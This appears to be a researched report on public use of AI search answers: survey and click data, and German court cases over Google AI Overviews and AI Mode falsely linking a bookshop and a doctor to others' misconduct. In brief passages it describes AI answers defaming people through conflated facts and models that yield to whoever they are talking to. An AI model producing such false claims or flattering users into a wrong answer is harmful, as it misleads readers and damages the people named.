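The difference between the voters seems the better explanation, but the evidence is limited because all the expert votes are on research questions. The voters' care may also matter more than their knowledge, since SciArena's first voters were trained to judge the answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, familiarity with a topic made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Asking researchers to vote on Search Arena's everyday questions, and the public to vote on SciArena's, would help test whether the difference between the voters is the cause.

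Developers use votes like those in Search Arena to train models, and a model trained this way could learn to treat irrelevant citations as nearly as good as supporting ones.

### How many people use AI answers and notice errors

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and six in ten read AI summaries in search results (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Of all adults surveyed, 42% used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news (Pew Research Center, 2026).

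Such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported that 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely. Together that makes 25%, nearly twice the share in the later survey. People who rarely get news from chatbots probably tend to say no when asked simply whether they do, which is a more likely explanation than use halving in six months.

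Weekly use of chatbots for news rose internationally from 7% to 10% in a year, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Use did not rise in several countries, including the US and the UK, according to the institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026).

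Among chatbot users, 44% said they trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of other people. Users may have learned from experience that the answers are good, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to try them. Some may also trust them because they have never noticed an error.

Stanford HAI reports that about half of US adults who get news from chatbots had come across information they believed to be inaccurate, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true. Because the survey counted people rather than answers, it is weak evidence of how many answers are wrong. If one answer in ten were wrong, a person who had asked 20 questions would have an 88% chance of having received at least one wrong answer. At that rate, many of the people who reported no errors had probably missed some, unless most of those surveyed had asked very few questions. The survey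 also can't show how many of the reported errors were correct answers.

### What people say and what they click

People say they click far more often than the browsing records show. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Of those who had seen AI answers in search results, 33% said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Half said they trusted the answers.

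The survey figures are shares of people and the browsing figures are shares of visits, so they aren't directly comparable. Someone who clicks a source in one overview out of fifty can truthfully answer "sometimes". But this difference can't easily explain the 33%. If those people had made all the recorded clicks on cited sources and seen as many overviews as everyone else, they would still have clicked in only about 3% of visits, which is too few to call "often".

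They may have been thinking of Google's ordinary results as well. People clicked on either kind of link in about 9% of visits with an overview. If the same third of people made all of those clicks, they would have clicked in about 27% of their visits, which some might well call "often". The rest of the gap could come from faulty memory, the wish to sound careful, or differences between countries, since the browsing records are only from the US.

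Surveys about chatbots are easy to misread too. In a survey across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Of those users, 42% said they always or often clicked through to news sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. They make up 4% of all respondents, but the key points of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* give the impression that only 4% of chatbot users regularly click through.

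Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports a lower figure from a UK survey, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked links. The survey was for a trade body of publishers, who lose readers when people don't click, but the figure may also be lower because the survey wasn't limited to people looking for news. The browsing records cover Google, not chatbots, so they can't show which figure is more accurate.

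Even when people click a chatbot's links, they aren't always checking its answer. In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 51% of those who clicked through from a chatbot said they wanted more detail, the most common reason given. They were, however, more likely than people who clicked through from search engines or social media to want to verify the news or learn about its source. A third of those who used chatbots for news asked the chatbot itself how reliable a source was. This kind of checking doesn't show up in click data, and it relies on the system the user is trying to check.

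In the 2025 survey, many people said they verified AI answers, especially on health and politics. If they do, they should click more often after searches on those subjects than after searches on trivial ones. Researchers could test this by sorting the browsing records by topic.

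## Individual cases and court rulings

Surveys and click records describe what people usually do with AI answers. Court rulings can describe a single wrong answer in detail, including the search terms, the wording, the cited pages and the company's reply. They can't show how often such errors happen, because hardly anyone would sue over a minor error, such as the wrong closing time for a museum, and people can't complain about answers they don't know exist.

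### A publisher linked to another company's scam

In January 2026, when people typed the name of the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24 into Google, it suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). If they accepted the suggestion, an AI Overview treated the search as a question and began its answer with "Yes", according to the ruling of the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026).

One version, from 20 January, described the shop as known for dubious business practices and listed signs of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. Another, from 26 January, accused the shop of billing people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never taken place. The overviews also gave advice, including "If you receive unjustified demands, do not pay", as translated in the law firm SKW Schwarz's commentary *When AI Answers Are No Longer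 Privileged* (2026).

The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business that didn't mention the bookshop or its publisher. None of the other linked pages connected them with that business either. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of error "entity conflation", in which facts that are true of one party end up in a false answer about another. The word "scam" probably brought the warning into the context, and the model then applied it to the company named in the search. The court thought an ordinary search would hardly have shown the warning at all, and certainly not first.

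A reader who opened that article could have noticed that it was about someone else. But the overview of 20 January also claimed that the shop often changed its name and web address to make it harder to identify. A reader who believed this could have taken the unfamiliar name in the article for one of the shop's aliases and become more convinced that the overview was right.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the ruling, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

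Google argued that some of the claims had a basis, because customers had complained online about unwarranted payment reminders, undelivered subscriptions and name changes. The court replied that reviews by unknown users don't prove what they allege, and that none described a link to the other business or people being tricked into subscriptions. A sworn statement denied any such link, and Google had no evidence against it.

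The court treated the remaining claims as false because German law required Google to show that damaging statements of fact were true, and it couldn't. So the ruling is weak evidence about whether the shop ever ignored a customer's letter, though it is good evidence that the overview confused two businesses.

On 28 May the court banned most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. It refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector, because the publisher hadn't shown it was false. The case was about an injunction, not damages, so the court didn't estimate lost sales. The publisher also didn't have to show that any particular customer had believed the overview.

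### A doctor given another professor's conviction

The second case concerns AI Mode, the part of Google's search engine where users can ask questions and follow-up questions. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a German lawyer's account, describes a doctor who was a professor and head of department at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On 28 August, a colleague told him what appeared in a search for his name and the word "Freistellung" (release from duties).

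AI Mode's answer attributed another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and several labour court cases to the doctor. The doctor had just left his post, which must have made the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

He wrote to Google that day, explained the mistake and asked it to delete the text. Google answered that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September didn't help either. A search with additional terms produced similar texts. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen banned the three versions he had complained about. The judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else.

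### Errors that did not reach a court

Some other well-known errors are much less well documented. Aral and colleagues describe several examples, which they credit to the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington. According to one answer from Google's AI search, studies had found that women who had an abortion were four times as likely to develop an infection and 2.4 times as likely to have a postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after childbirth). The study it referred to had found these higher risks in women who did not have the abortion. Aral and colleagues don't give the search terms or any reply from Google, and they don't describe anyone who acted on the answer.

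Here the model seems to have found the right study and copied the right numbers but attached them to the wrong group. A filter that counts how many of an answer's words appear in the source, as part of Hintsanen's does, would probably miss this error. A reader who opened the study would have a good chance of catching it. Even without the study, a reader might notice that bleeding after childbirth is an odd risk to attribute to women who had ended a pregnancy, but someone who already believed that abortion is dangerous would have little reason to check.

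In another example, someone asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which doesn't exist. Perplexity and the Arc search engine both described it confidently, with graphs and worthless references that a suspicious reader could at least have checked. The question resembles the false-premise questions in the audit by Suzgun and colleagues.

A third example is less clearly an error. A search for "beneficial effects of nicotine" produced a list that included better mood, better concentration and reduced appetite. The list may well be accurate, and it answers the query. If it misled anyone, it did so by leaving out the harms, and checking each statement against its source would not detect that omission.

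### Whether readers should have checked the links

The Munich court rejected Google's defence that users could check an overview through its links and generally know they need to, because they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that both points might be true, but held that whoever makes a false statement is normally still responsible for it, even if further research could disprove it.

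The judges compared the self-contained overview to the front page of a newspaper. German courts recognise that many people read only the front page, so a self-contained statement there can be unlawful regardless of what the article inside adds.

The court also pointed out that the overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. That is a fair reply to the claim that everyone should check everything, but a summary can still save time if readers check only the answers that matter to them. The harder problem is that a wrong answer may give them no particular reason to check, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

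A simpler objection to Google's defence in both cases is that the person harmed was not the person who could have checked the answer. The doctor knew he had no conviction, but he needed other people to open the links and could not make them do so. A court might rule differently if the claimant were a reader who had relied on a wrong answer and ignored a link that contradicted it.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a very different view of what users understand. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. People had typed requests such as "name scent twins" of a particular perfume, and the answers named sellers and linked to their shops. Nobody argued that the answers were false. The court ruled that Google had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication.

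The Berlin judges thought that a reasonably attentive user recognises these texts as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to produce content of its own. In their view, this applies even if the text doesn't refer explicitly to its sources. SKW Schwarz argues that the two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the perfume answers largely kept to what the linked pages said, while the Munich overview went beyond it.

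That and the different areas of law explain the different outcomes, but the courts still disagree about how much control Google has. In Berlin, the content depended on what other people had published, and the judges saw no sign that Google steered it. In Munich, the judges held Google responsible because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. A mistake like the one about the bookshop fits the Munich court's description better, since no other website had made the claim.

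Neither court cited a survey or experiment on how users see these answers. The click records described earlier suggest that the Munich court was right to doubt that readers check them. The records are also consistent with the Berlin court's assumption, because people may understand that they are reading a summary of other websites and still not open them.

### What the operator can check

German law treats ordinary search results more leniently. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that search engine operators don't have to examine pages before listing them and must act only when someone points out an obvious violation of the law. The court reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that the operators usually have no contact with the people who wrote the pages.

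The Munich court found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews, because people can use the internet without them and Google can compare an overview with its cited pages without contacting anyone. The court added that the publisher would otherwise have had little protection, because it couldn't sue the linked websites over a claim they had never made.

The comparison the Munich court had in mind is the test auditors use to check whether citations support a statement. It would have exposed the mistake about the bookshop, but if Google deleted everything that an automatic checker such as HallOumi rejected, it would also lose many good statements. After a complaint, a person can read the pages instead. The court considered whether the duty to check might begin only once someone complained, but didn't need to decide, because Google had received complaints and still hadn't made the comparison.

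The Aachen court suggested a different check, saying that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. Perhaps it would have, but this is a poor general test because models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Someone who really had been convicted might also get the model to back down by denying it. Comparing the answer with the original reports is safer.

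Correcting one answer may not solve the problem either, because Google generates a new text for each search. In Munich, Google argued that the disputed overview no longer appeared, but the court replied that nobody could rule out its return. The changing text also makes errors hard to prove. Google disputed that the overviews had appeared as described, and the publisher relied on copies emailed at the time. Pfitzer therefore advises people to take screenshots that show the search terms, date and time.

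Both decisions against Google are interim ones by regional courts. In June, Google announced that it would appeal the Munich ruling, which a spokesperson described as "not yet final", according to the trade magazine Security Management. The Munich court accepted that Google can invoke freedom of opinion in principle, but gave this little weight because the overview came from an algorithm, not from anyone's convictions, and rested on false facts. Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied AI statements any protection as free speech.

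Google has also repeated its argument that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). In a statement quoted in Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google said that the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. One case can't settle whether that is true, but seven months after the overviews about the bookshop, AI Mode made the same kind of mistake about the doctor, and Google declined to correct it when he explained what was wrong.
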